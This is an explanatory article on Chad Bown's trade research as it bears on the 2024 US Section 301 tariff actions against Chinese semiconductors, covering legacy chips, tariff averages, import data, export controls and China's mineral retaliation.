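# Chad Bown on the 2024 Section 301 tariff actions against Chinese semiconductors

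## The two tariff actions of 2024 and Bown's position at the time

Chad P. Bown is an American economist who studies trade policy at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington. He was chief economist of the US State Department from January 2024 to January 2025. During that time, President Joe Biden's administration took two actions against Chinese semiconductors under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. In May 2024 it said it would raise the US tariff on them from 25 to 50 percent. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into China's production of older kinds of chips, which could lead to a further tariff. Most of Bown's published work relevant to these actions dates from before or after his time in office.

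### Section 301, legacy chips and two neighbouring policies

Section 301 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade negotiations for the president, investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), USTR must find that a practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens or restricts US commerce. A practice that breaks no trade agreement can still be unreasonable if it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable", a phrase USTR used in its notice of the December 2024 case.

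USTR can open a case without waiting for a company to complain. It must then ask the foreign government for consultations, and it generally has twelve months to reach a finding. If the two sides do not settle, USTR may impose duties, withdraw trade concessions or restrict access to the US market in other ways, without a vote in Congress. A Section 301 tariff is set as a percentage of the value of the goods, and the US importer pays it on top of the ordinary duty.

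Legacy chips, which officials also call mature-node or foundational chips, are semiconductors made with older manufacturing processes. A node is a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques, labelled in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a more advanced process. The Congressional Research Service puts the usual boundary at 22 or 28 nanometres and counts everything larger as legacy. The boundary is a convention, and Chinese industrial policy treats 28-nanometre technology as advanced.

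Cars, household appliances, industrial equipment and most weapons run largely on such chips. In 2023 they made up 88 percent of the chips sold worldwide by volume but only 40 percent by value, which implies that the average advanced chip sold for roughly eleven times as much. China's share of the world market for chips between 28 and 65 nanometres rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 31.5 percent in 2023, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights cited by the Congressional Research Service. These figures do not measure how many Chinese chips the United States buys.

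The United States also uses export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike tariffs, which apply to imports, these controls apply to exports from the United States and its partners. They do not restrict most commercial dealings with China.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (CHIPS Act) subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for it, including $39 billion for companies that build, modernise or expand factories. The law also gives chip companies a 25 percent tax credit on investment. Companies that accept awards may not make chips below the 28-nanometre node in China for ten years.

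### From 25 to 50 percent

The tariff that Biden doubled dates from Donald Trump's first term, and USTR's *Initiation of Second Four-Year Review Process* (2026) gives its official history. In August 2017 USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's practices on technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation. In April 2018 it found the practices unreasonable or discriminatory and proposed a 25 percent duty on goods worth about $50 billion a year. On 6 July 2018 it imposed the duty on 818 tariff lines (the numbered product categories that customs officers use) with about $34 billion of annual trade. On 23 August it added 279 lines with about $16 billion. Chinese semiconductors became subject to the duty on the later date, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin notes in *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip*.

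Section 301 duties expire after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks USTR, in the last sixty days, to keep them. A single request prevents the duties from expiring and requires USTR to carry out a four-year review, in which it considers how effective the duties have been, what other measures it could take, and how the duties have affected the US economy, including consumers.

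USTR took public comments for the first such review from 15 November 2022 to 17 January 2023 and published its conclusions on 14 May 2024, according to the chronology in its *Four Year Review*. Based on the review, Biden directed USTR to raise Section 301 duties on about $18 billion of Chinese imports, including semiconductors. The rate on electric vehicles rose from 25 to 100 percent and the rate on solar cells from 25 to 50 percent. Rates also rose for steel and aluminium, batteries, some critical minerals, port cranes and medical supplies. The semiconductor rate was to rise from 25 to 50 percent "by 2025", and the increase took effect on 1 January 2025.

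The White House gave reasons specific to chips. It expected China to account for almost half of all new capacity for certain legacy wafers over the next three to five years, and it feared that this expansion would drive out firms that have to earn a return. It recalled that shortages of legacy chips and other supplies during the pandemic had pushed up the prices of cars, appliances and medical devices. It also presented the higher tariff as a way to protect the investments the CHIPS Act was subsidising.

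These reasons do not quite fit the legal basis. The 50 percent rate modifies the 2018 action, which rests on a finding about technology transfer. The White House was worried about overcapacity, meaning more manufacturing capacity than demand can absorb at prices that cover costs. As of May 2024, USTR had made no Section 301 finding specifically about China's chip industry.

### The investigation of December 2024

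Seven months later, on 23 December 2024, USTR announced an investigation into what it called China's "targeting of the semiconductor industry for dominance" (USTR 2024). Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, said China pursued market-share targets and used anticompetitive, non-market means to reach them.

The investigation began with legacy chips. Unlike the existing tariff, it covered chips that reach the United States as components of other products, in industries such as defence, cars, medical devices, aerospace, telecommunications and the power grid. It also covered silicon carbide substrates, the thin slices of material on which manufacturers build chips that must withstand high voltages and temperatures, and other wafers used to make chips.

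China refused to hold consultations, according to USTR. USTR received 26 comments and held a public hearing on 11 March 2025, according to its notice of the outcome. By then Trump was president again, and the decision fell to his administration.

USTR issued its determination on 23 December 2025, exactly a year after opening the investigation. It found China's practices unreasonable on three grounds: the Chinese government's "extraordinary control" over the industry and the non-market advantages it gives Chinese firms; anticompetitive practices; and efforts to make other countries dependent on Chinese supplies and to displace foreign firms. USTR concluded that these practices undercut investment in the US industry and created risks for sectors that depend on Chinese chips.

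After this finding, USTR set the new tariff at zero. The rate is to rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that USTR must announce by 24 May 2027. Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026), a note from another law firm, says the new duty is added to the 50 percent. At a hypothetical new rate of 25 percent, the total Section 301 tariff on Chinese chips would be 75 percent.

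Sheppard Mullin's lawyers interpret the unspecified tariff rate in the notice as a bargaining device. The United States and China had agreed to a one-year truce in autumn 2025. A zero rate left the truce intact, and leaving the later rate open gave Trump something to raise or lower as talks continued. The Congressional Research Service also links the delay to efforts to reach a trade deal.

The new tariff applies to the same 18 tariff lines as the 50 percent rate, including high-purity silicon, treated wafers, diodes, transistors, processors, memories and amplifiers. The descriptions that Sheppard Mullin reproduces do not mention a process node, so the duty would apply to both advanced and older Chinese chips in those lines, although the investigation behind it started with legacy chips. USTR also investigated embedded chips, which enter the country inside products such as cars and washing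 machines, but neither duty applies to them because the tariff lines exclude finished goods. The Congressional Research Service lists a tariff on products that contain Chinese chips among the measures Congress could still require.

### The tariffs in December 2026

No announcement up to early December 2026 has altered either rate. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, updated on 20 August 2026, still listed the new tariff as 0 percent until June 2027. The 50 percent rate came up for renewal that summer because the 2018 duties had reached the end of their second four years. IANS's *US keeps China trade actions in place* (2026) reported that USTR said on 7 October it would keep both 2018 actions in force. For the August 2018 action, which covers chips, 57 US producers and 19 trade associations had requested continuation. USTR has yet to finish the second review and could still modify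 the duties.

The talks of November 2026 did not settle the matter either. Just before the truce was due to expire on 10 November, China extended its side to 10 January 2027. A plan for reciprocal tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods was still unfinished, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that day that the meeting was friendly but that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described the tariff deal as unfinished.

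A newer case could change the tariff on Chinese chips. On 25 November USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China, burdens US commerce. It proposed tariffs of up to 20 percent on most Chinese goods and up to 10 percent on some, with others exempt. The tariffs are not in force, and comments close on 5 January 2027. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) does not specify which treatment would apply to semiconductors.

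Accounts also differ on how the proposed duty would combine with older ones. Newsroom America reported that USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account and did not simply add the new rate to them. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reported that the new tariff would add to at least some existing duties and raise the total above 40 percent on certain products. The difference matters a good deal for chips, which are already subject to a 50 percent duty.

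The United States also has chip tariffs under Section 232, a different law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain semiconductors under this law on 14 January 2026. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that it exempts chips for US data centres, and that a review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of a broader tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States. On 4 December 2026 further Section 232 duties began on polysilicon and products made from it, including treated wafers, which overlap with two of the 18 lines in the Section 301 chip tariff. None of these measures resulted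 from the December 2024 investigation.

### Bown's year in government

Bown earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Wisconsin, Madison. He was a lead economist at the World Bank, and in 2010 and 2011 he served on the White House Council of Economic Advisers as senior economist for international trade and investment. From 2016 to 2023 he was a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute, where he wrote on industrial policy, supply chains and the enforcement of trade rules. He also hosted *Trade Talks*, a podcast about the economics of trade policy.

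He became the State Department's chief economist on 29 January 2024 and stopped the podcast when he took office. He left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, returned to the Peterson Institute, and restarted the podcast in February.

Both actions fall within Bown's time in government. USTR had stopped taking comments for the four-year review a year before he arrived, and it published the result three and a half months into his term. It opened the legacy-chip investigation 25 days before he left. He was out of government by the time USTR held that investigation's hearing, made its finding and chose a zero tariff rate.

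No public statement by Bown about either action from his time in office has come to light. Neither the White House's May announcement nor USTR's December announcement mentions him or the State Department's economists. USTR consulted an inter-agency committee before it opened the December investigation, so other departments could contribute, but this does not show what Bown advised or whether anyone asked him. Serving officials do not usually comment in public on their own government's measures, so his silence is weak evidence of his opinion.

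His views on the two actions therefore have to come from his research. He has kept detailed records of US and Chinese tariffs and of the trade they affect, including US imports of Chinese semiconductors after the 2018 tariff. He has also written a policy history of US export controls on the chip industry and analysed the subsidies that the US and other governments pay to chip manufacturers.

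## What Bown's tariff records and import figures show

Bown keeps two running records of the trade war at the Peterson Institute: a chart of the average tariffs that the United States and China charge each other, and a timeline of trade policy events. The chart includes the doubled chip tariff only as a small part of a single average. His figures on US chip imports after 2018 are better evidence of what a tariff on Chinese chips does.

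### The timeline and the chart

Bown and Melina Kolb started the first timeline in late March 2018, when Washington and Beijing were announcing tariffs within days of each other. Bown (2021) explains in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement* that, without a timeline, it would soon have been unclear who had acted first and which tariffs were responses to which. Its successor is "Trump's trade war timeline 2.0". The World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025* reproduces a selection of entries from the version of 20 November 2025, including tariffs, Chinese retaliation, export controls, court rulings and rounds of talks. The selection starts on 1 February 2025, so it contains neither of the 2024 actions. That version also predates USTR's finding on legacy chips by a month.

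Dated records matter because tariff announcements often differed from the actual measures. The tariffs announced in April 2018 were said to cover $50 billion in trade, but Bown matched the product list to 2017 trade data and counted only $45.7 billion. The 50 percent tariff on chips took effect more than seven months after it was announced.

The chart, which Bown has updated since September 2019, tracks the average tariff that the United States and China each impose on the other's goods and the share of those goods that the new tariffs cover.

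| Date | US average tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese average tariff on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade war | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| September 2018 | 12.0% | 18.3% |
| January 2021 | over 19% | over 20% |
| 20 January 2025 | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| 10 April 2025 | 134.7% | 106.6% |
| 11 October 2025 | 57.6% | 32.6% |

In a 2025 EconoFact interview, *Assessing the Impact of the Liberation Day Tariffs*, Bown called the rise in the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 3 to 19 percent in Trump's first term "a really big deal". The Congressional Research Service put the average at about 34 percent on 20 February 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US Congressional Research Briefing on US-China tariffs* (2026), and at about 36.5 percent in July, according to Legis1. The February figure leaves out exemptions and Section 232 tariffs, so it may not be comparable with Bown's.

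### How much a chip tariff moves the average

An average tariff weights each product's tariff by that product's share of trade. Using shares of US imports from China can understate the average, because tariffs reduce imports of the taxed products. Suppose China exports two products in equal amounts, and the United States puts a 100 percent tariff on one and none on the other. If Americans stop buying the taxed product, its share of imports falls to zero, and so does the average tariff.

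Bown avoids this by weighting each product by its share of China's exports to the rest of the world. In the example, his method gives 50 percent. *Comments for the Record*, a submission to USTR by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, gives a trade-weighted average tariff of 11.82 percent on Chinese goods during Biden's term, when Bown's figure was about 19 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from the different weights.

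If a product group has a share s of trade and its tariff rises by d percentage points, the average tariff rises by s times d. The United States imported $4 billion of chips from China in 2023, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller 2025), an American Enterprise Institute report. TariffTax (2026), a tariff information site that credits the Census Bureau, puts all US imports from China at $438 billion in 2024. The figures are a year apart, but they put chips at about 0.9 percent of the total. Raising the chip tariff by 25 points adds 0.009 × 25, or about 0.2 points, to an average weighted by US imports.

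The effect is larger with Bown's weights because China sells far more chips to the rest of the world than to the United States. Bown reports in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) that China accounted for 20 percent of world semiconductor exports in 2019, when world trade in semiconductors was $687 billion. That is about $137 billion, or 5.5 percent of China's roughly $2.5 trillion of goods exports that year. At that weight, the same 25 points would add about 1.4 points to the average. This is a rough estimate, and the customs codes behind it also include solar cells, whose tariff rose by 25 points as well.

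The estimate is close to what happened. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US-China Tariffs, 2018-2025*, a page from an online textbook, gives the average US tariff on Chinese goods as about 19.3 percent from 2020. Bown's chart shows 20.8 percent on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after the 50 percent chip rate began. The 1.5-point increase also reflects tariffs on electric vehicles, steel and the other goods in Biden's package, so the chart alone does not show how much of it came from chips.

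The tariff from the December 2024 investigation is still zero, so it has added nothing to the average. A hypothetical 25 percent rate would add 0.2 or 1.4 percentage points, depending on the weights.

The effect on industry can be large even when the average changes little, because the average does not reflect that a carmaker missing one cheap chip cannot finish the car.

### Chip imports after the 2018 tariff

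Bown and Wang (2024) report in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* that the volume of US semiconductor imports from China fell by roughly half in the three years after the United States imposed the 25 percent tariff. They write that US buyers could not fully switch to other foreign suppliers, which contributed to the chip shortage of 2021. The article came out in autumn 2024, while Bown was at the State Department, but this finding concerns the original tariff, not its doubling.

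Bown (2021) had made the same argument during the shortage. In *The Missing Chips*, a July 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that the United States bought half as many chips from China in 2020 as before the trade war. Imports from elsewhere had not made up the difference, even though the world market for chips was growing.

The later article takes its figure from a study Bown published at the Peterson Institute in October 2022, which compared chips with other taxed products. Lee reported in *Trade war tariffs have collapsed US imports of Chinese IT hardware* that US imports of Chinese IT hardware and consumer electronics subject to the tariffs fell by 62 percent, while imports of the same goods from the rest of the world rose by 60 percent. Mexico and Taiwan became sizeable suppliers of these goods, but nothing similar happened with chips.

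The likely reason is that few other companies wanted the business. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US imports of Chinese IT hardware and consumer electronics dropped*, the study noted that Chinese factories make large volumes of legacy chips at low margins. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, two of the largest chipmakers, prefer to make advanced chips, which earn more.

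China's share of US chip imports by volume fell from 47 percent before July 2018 to 39 percent immediately after the tariffs. By value, its share was about a tenth in 2023, or $4 billion of $40 billion, according to Miller's figures. The years differ, but the contrast is consistent with a trade in cheap chips, and it explains how these chips can matter so much to manufacturers while carrying so little weight in an average tariff.

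Bown does not estimate how much of the shortage the tariff caused. He and Wang attribute much of it to the pandemic, which disrupted production while people working from home bought more electronics. A winter storm in Texas shut down chip factories in February 2021, Taiwan had a drought, and Japan had an earthquake and a factory fire. Chinese companies were also stockpiling chips because they feared tighter US export controls.

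Comparing imports before and after 2018 cannot separate these causes. The best evidence that the tariff had an effect of its own is the early drop from 47 to 39 percent, which came before the pandemic and before the first US controls on chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019. The further decline by 2020 and 2021 is harder to attribute.

The import figures also do not show who made the chips. Bown's 2020 article describes how China packages chips that other countries manufacture. Packaging is often the last step before export, so if a company moved its packaging from China to Malaysia, US imports from China could fall even though the same factory still made the chips.

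Bown cites studies of the 2018 tariffs by several groups of economists that consistently contradicted Trump's statement that China bore the cost. US chip companies opposed the tariff on Chinese semiconductors, although they shared many of the complaints about China's practices. China's retaliation left out integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment, which its factories needed.

### Chips inside other products

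If a US manufacturer imports a $10 Chinese chip, a 50 percent tariff raises the chip's cost to $15. A competitor in another country can put the same chip into a $200 device and ship the device to the United States without owing the chip tariff. The device may be subject to its own duty, but that duty does not depend on where the chip came from. The tariff therefore raises the US manufacturer's costs by $5, or 2.5 percent of the device's price, and leaves the foreign competitor's costs unchanged.

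The United States probably imports more chips by value inside other goods than it does separately. Miller estimates that Americans use about a quarter of the world's chips, worth $156 billion in 2024. US factories make about $68 billion of chips and direct imports add $40 billion, so around $50 billion must arrive inside other goods. The estimate covers chips from all countries and assumes that the US share of world chip use is in line with its share of the world economy.

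Miller concludes that the United States should tax the Chinese chips inside imported products. He argues that a tariff on chips imported separately misses most of the foreign chips Americans use and raises costs for US makers of cars, medical devices and aerospace equipment. Taxing the chip content would add the same $5 to the foreign device in the example. He would apply the tax only to countries with serious trade barriers in chips, above all China, because he considers Chinese subsidies the main distortion in the market. Bown has not publicly endorsed the proposal.

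Chips inside imported products are hard to identify because customs records describe the finished product and do not list its components or their origins. An importer would need to know which chips a device contains, who made them and what each one cost, and the companies that know may be several steps back in the supply chain. The tariff on a 40-cent chip would be 20 cents, which could easily be less than the cost of the paperwork. Officials would also need a rule for chips manufactured in China and packaged elsewhere.

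USTR has not attempted this, and its 18 tariff lines cover a narrower range of products than the Section 232 chip investigation is considering, as Cassidy Levy Kent points out in *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*. The Section 232 chip tariff does reach some products. TecEx, which handles customs for importers, lists it as applying to "certain semiconductors and derivative products".

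There may also be a reason not to tax devices too heavily. *Global Value Chains and Trade Policy* (2026), by Blanchard, Bown and Robert Johnson, models how governments set tariffs when finished goods contain parts from several countries. If a phone assembled in China contains American technology, a US tariff on the phone also hurts the American supplier. If a car made in the United States contains Chinese parts, some of the benefit of a US tariff on imported cars goes to the Chinese supplier. The model predicts lower tariffs in both cases, and this pattern appears in data from 14 countries between 1995 and 2015.

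### Tariffs on inputs and the move away from China

Bown has studied how tariffs affect companies that buy the taxed goods as inputs, working with Paola Conconi, Aksel Erbahar and Lorenzo Trimarchi. In an early account, *Trade protection along supply chains* (2021), they found that US antidumping duties on Chinese goods raised production costs in the industries that used those goods. Antidumping duties are tariffs on imports that the government finds to be priced unfairly low. Employment, wages, sales and investment fell in the industries that used the taxed goods.

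The current version of *Trade protection along supply chains*, by Conconi, Bown and colleagues, uses data on US antidumping duties, anti-subsidy duties and temporary safeguard tariffs from 1989 to 2020. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* has accepted it, according to Bown's 2026 *Curriculum Vita*.

Industries often seek protection when they are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of protected and unprotected industries would be misleading. Bown and his co-authors instead use differences in tariffs that arise from electoral politics. Different states become swing states in different presidential terms, and some industries are more exposed to these changes than others, so these differences depend more on votes than on an industry's prospects. They find that such protection increased job growth in the protected industries, reduced it in the industries that bought from them,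 and led to a net loss of jobs in the United States.

Many industries use chips, so the same mechanism could apply to the 50 percent tariff. The paper covers other kinds of duties, which were often above 100 percent, and does not estimate the effect of the chip tariff. That effect might be smaller because the tariff applies to so little direct trade.

In July 2026, Bown reported in *How did Trump’s 2025 trade war affect the decoupling of US–China supply* that US imports of smartphones, laptops, monitors and game consoles did not fall sharply in 2025, although Trump's tariffs hit the Chinese versions for the first time. Multinational companies had already set up production in India and Vietnam and quickly switched to buying from there. A chart by Bown in Asia Times shows that most personal computers sold in the United States now come from Vietnam.

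Importers of clothing and footwear did not make the same move. Bown suggests that tariffs on other countries had also risen, so the difference from China's tariffs was too small to justify switching. He also warns against treating every shift in trade as a move away from China. Much of the longer-term growth in imports from Taiwan and Mexico came from demand for AI data centre equipment.

The electronics companies could switch because the other factories already existed. Buyers of legacy chips after 2018 had no such alternative, and a higher tariff does not by itself create one. The move to Vietnam also makes embedded chips harder to tax, because a laptop assembled there can contain Chinese chips and still avoid both the chip tariff and the tariffs on goods from China.

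## How Bown connects export controls to China's legacy chips

When Biden doubled the chip tariff, the White House cited the legacy-chip capacity that China was adding. Bown and Wang argue that US export controls were one reason for this expansion. The controls kept Chinese companies from buying equipment to make advanced chips but left them free to make more of the older ones.

### The argument

Bown and his co-author Dan Wang, then a fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, begin their account of the controls in 2019, when the Trump administration started to restrict chip sales to Huawei. The first rules had a serious gap because many of the advanced chips that Huawei needed were designed by American companies but made in Taiwan and South Korea, beyond the reach of US law. US officials then barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. Those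 factories relied on American equipment and design software, so they had to give up either Huawei or their American suppliers.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration used the same leverage against China's chip industry as a whole by restricting exports of the most sophisticated chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment. Such controls fail if other countries sell the same goods. Japan and the Netherlands, which also have major equipment makers, adopted similar rules in 2023. Bown and Wang add in parentheses that the US controls would not affect Chinese plants making older chips.

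They return to those plants in their conclusion, writing that Chinese firms were responding to the controls by investing heavily in legacy chips, "which might require a further US policy response". They give no figures for this investment and do not explain why the controls would cause it. Their reasoning is probably that a company unable to buy the tools for advanced chips can still grow by buying the tools for older ones.

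Bown and Wang explain that such a strategy could succeed if demand grows mainly for the simpler chips in electric vehicles and consumer electronics, and less for the advanced chips in smartphones and data servers. Chinese companies could then outcompete established firms on volume. Bown and Wang think it equally plausible that Chinese firms fail to grow much. They also describe a surge in demand for AI chips, which favours the advanced end of the market.

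The controls also give many Chinese companies that used to buy from US firms a reason to choose domestic chips. Bown and Wang calculate that China accounts for roughly 30 percent of sales at Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia, and for half or more at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. Any shift to domestic chips could extend to legacy chips, even though the controls do not cover them, because a Chinese carmaker may worry that the next round will.

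Extra domestic orders could also lower Chinese costs. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that unit costs fell 20 percent each time a producer's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, three doublings would cut unit costs roughly in half. The study covers 1974 to 1992, and costs for today's legacy chips may fall more slowly.

Bown and Wang suggest that the export controls could create an opening for Chinese firms, and they cite a precedent from the 1980s. In 1986 Japan agreed, under threat of US tariffs, to limit its chip exports. The agreement supported chip prices, which allowed producers elsewhere to enter the market profitably. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999, and Taiwan's doubled to 9 percent in the decade to 1999.

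The evidence for both effects is thin and comes from Wang's earlier writing. The claim about investment in legacy chips relies on an opinion article he published in the *New York Times* in July 2023. The claim about the change in what Chinese companies buy relies on his July 2021 essay, which appeared fifteen months before the October 2022 controls and so can only describe the effects of earlier controls. Bown endorsed both claims, but neither is based on his own trade data.

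Lee Branstetter, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw a similar effect among the restricted products. In *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024), he writes that the controls gave Chinese firms strong incentives to replace American components, and that Huawei did so faster than expected. His account does little to confirm the claim about legacy chips, because he relies partly on Bown and Wang and his example concerns advanced technology.

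### What the article says about tariffs

The Peterson Institute issued Bown and Wang's article as a working paper at the start of 2024, and the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published it that autumn. Biden announced the 50 percent tariff in May, between the two publications, but the journal version mentions only the 25 percent tariff. The latest government document the article cites dates from 4 January 2024, before Bown joined the State Department.

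The remark about a further response is therefore a forecast, not a comment on the increase or a recommendation for a tariff. The response could equally be a subsidy, an antidumping duty or a wider export control. Bown and Wang link the 25 percent tariff to the 2021 shortage. They also recall that when supply exceeded demand in the 1980s and 1990s, chip companies sought antidumping and anti-subsidy duties, which sometimes reduced competition further.

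### Export controls or Chinese policy

China was promoting its chip industry long before October 2022. In 2014 its State Council issued guidelines for the industry, and the government launched an investment fund, the Big Fund, that has raised tens of billions of dollars. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set targets for Chinese chip firms' market shares at home and abroad. In 2019 the OECD reported that state support over five years had exceeded 30 percent of annual revenue at Tsinghua Unigroup and the contract chipmaker SMIC.

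Bown and Wang report all of this. But when they explain why other countries' producers struggle to compete in legacy chips, they point to China's state-supported factories and do not mention the export controls.

USTR also based its December 2025 finding on Chinese state targeting. Section 301 concerns what a foreign government does, so USTR did not need to estimate how much US export controls had added to the expansion.

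The timing suggests that the October 2022 controls were not the main cause of China's legacy chip expansion, at least at first. China's share of the market for 28- to 65-nanometre chips was already rising fast between 2020 and 2023. A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so most 2023 output probably came from plants planned before October 2022. The earlier controls on Huawei and SMIC could have influenced those plans. The 2021 shortage could have too, because it gave chipmakers everywhere a commercial reason to expand.

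The two causes may also have worked together. State support could explain why Chinese firms had so much money to invest, while the controls could explain why more of it went into older chips. If the controls caused much of the expansion, the tariff is partly a remedy for a side effect of another US policy. If China would have built the same factories anyway, relaxing the controls would not reduce the flow of legacy chips.

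Dated investment plans, broken down by chip type, would help separate the causes. Researchers could compare companies that lost access to advanced equipment with companies that had only made older chips. Suppose that after October 2022 the first group raised its planned legacy capacity from 100,000 to 180,000 wafers a month, and the second from 100,000 to 150,000. The second group's increase of 50,000 would show the effect of general state support and demand, and the additional 30,000 in the first group would be the estimated effect of the controls.

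That estimate would be too high if Beijing had given the restricted companies extra money for reasons unrelated to the controls, so researchers would also need subsidy records. Bown and Wang warn that China's are opaque and suggest inferring the size of the subsidies indirectly, as Panle Jia Barwick and her co-authors did for Chinese shipbuilding. To measure the effect on customers, researchers could check purchasing records to see whether Chinese companies switched to domestic suppliers for chips that the United States had not restricted. No study appears to have made either comparison.

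Bown has since put more weight on Chinese policy. In a June 2026 interview with The Wire China about *How to Win a Trade War*, the book he wrote with Soumaya Keynes of the *Financial Times*, he called China's subsidies and industrial policy "huge contributors to the trade war". He identified Made in China 2025 as the source of the change in China's approach. In another interview about the book, which Krugman published under the same title, he admitted that he had missed the plan's significance in 2015. Both interviews covered the trade war as a whole, so his remarks do not retract the narrower claim about export controls and legacy chips.

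Bown told The Wire China that China might come to dominate the market for legacy chips. He cited Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, as an example. In 2025 an interruption in its chip supply nearly shut down carmakers in the United States and elsewhere.

### What a tariff and an export control can each do

A tariff limits what Americans buy from China, while an export control limits what China can buy and therefore what it can make. The difference is large for legacy chips because the United States is a small direct customer. Its direct imports of Chinese chips in 2023 equaled only about 3 percent of China's estimated semiconductor exports in 2019. Even if the tariff stopped this trade, Chinese factories could still sell at home and to other export markets. In 2020, China accounted for 34 percent of world chip demand from makers of electronic equipment.

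An export control on the equipment used to make older chips could slow the construction of Chinese factories. It would reduce sales for American, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers and need the agreement of their governments, whereas the United States can impose a tariff alone. Bown and Wang do not propose extending the controls to this equipment.

In *Export Controls* (2020), Bown writes that an export control imposed for legitimate national security reasons can be the "first-best" policy, which is economists' term for a measure that acts directly on the source of a problem. If the danger is that an advanced American chip will end up in a Chinese weapon, restricting the sale of that chip addresses it directly.

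The best measure for legacy chips depends on what concerns the United States. If the concern is that American manufacturers rely on Chinese chips, a tariff at least affects their direct purchases, although it misses chips embedded in imported products. If the concern is that Chinese output will drive other producers out of business worldwide, a US tariff has little effect, and the existing export controls may make the problem worse.

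Keynes answered the question about export controls in the Wire China interview, and Bown did not add a view of his own. She said the controls have unintended consequences, but that she had seen no sign that these outweighed the benefits. She was discussing advanced chips for AI.

### Retaliation with minerals

China has often responded to export controls by restricting mineral exports. After the Netherlands announced its controls on chipmaking equipment in June 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. Bown and Wang report that China produced 98 percent of the world's gallium in 2022 and supplied 54 percent of US imports of germanium metal between 2018 and 2021. China also responded in 2023 by barring companies in key infrastructure projects from buying chips from Micron, a US memory maker, and by blocking Intel's takeover of the Israeli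 chipmaker Tower, which it declined to approve.

On 3 December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *China Retaliates Against U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions by Banning Critical Mineral Exports* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes the ban as retaliation for new US limits on chip exports. The ban came twenty days before USTR opened its legacy-chip investigation, so it cannot have been a response to that case.

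In 2025 China began restricting mineral exports in response to tariffs as well. It restricted seven of the seventeen rare earth elements on 4 April, two days after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China stopped rare earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chip. Other countries lost supplies too. In October China introduced its strictest controls yet, which covered products with even traces of Chinese material. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, says these controls strengthened China's position before a meeting between Trump and Xi.

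Minerals suit this purpose because restricting them hurts the other side much more than it hurts China. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Combs (2025) contrasts mineral restrictions with blanket tariffs, which directly damage the economy of the country that imposes them.

Export controls and very broad tariffs set off these responses. The 50 percent tariff on chips was narrow, applying to only a few billion dollars of imports. It does less to slow China's factories than a wider equipment control would, but it also gives China less reason to cut off minerals, which may be an advantage.

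### Bown's proposals for a settlement

Bown has written two papers on this kind of conflict since leaving office. In *How export restrictions threaten economic security* (2025), he argues that fear of foreign export restrictions partly explains the recent turn to tariffs and industrial policy. Governments worry about losing access to semiconductors, minerals, medical supplies and other essential goods, so they try to move production to safer places and keep it there. He argues that if they want to cooperate on this, they must also promise to limit export restrictions against each other.

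This reasoning fits the legacy-chip investigation, since one of USTR's concerns was dependence on Chinese supplies. It also applies to U.S. export controls, which give Chinese companies the same reason to find domestic suppliers.

In the second paper, *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war*, Bown (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on how to reduce their dependence on each other. He argues that both countries tried to do this in 2025 without coordinating or explaining their plans. The resulting tariffs and export restrictions caused shortages that nearly forced carmakers around the world to stop production.

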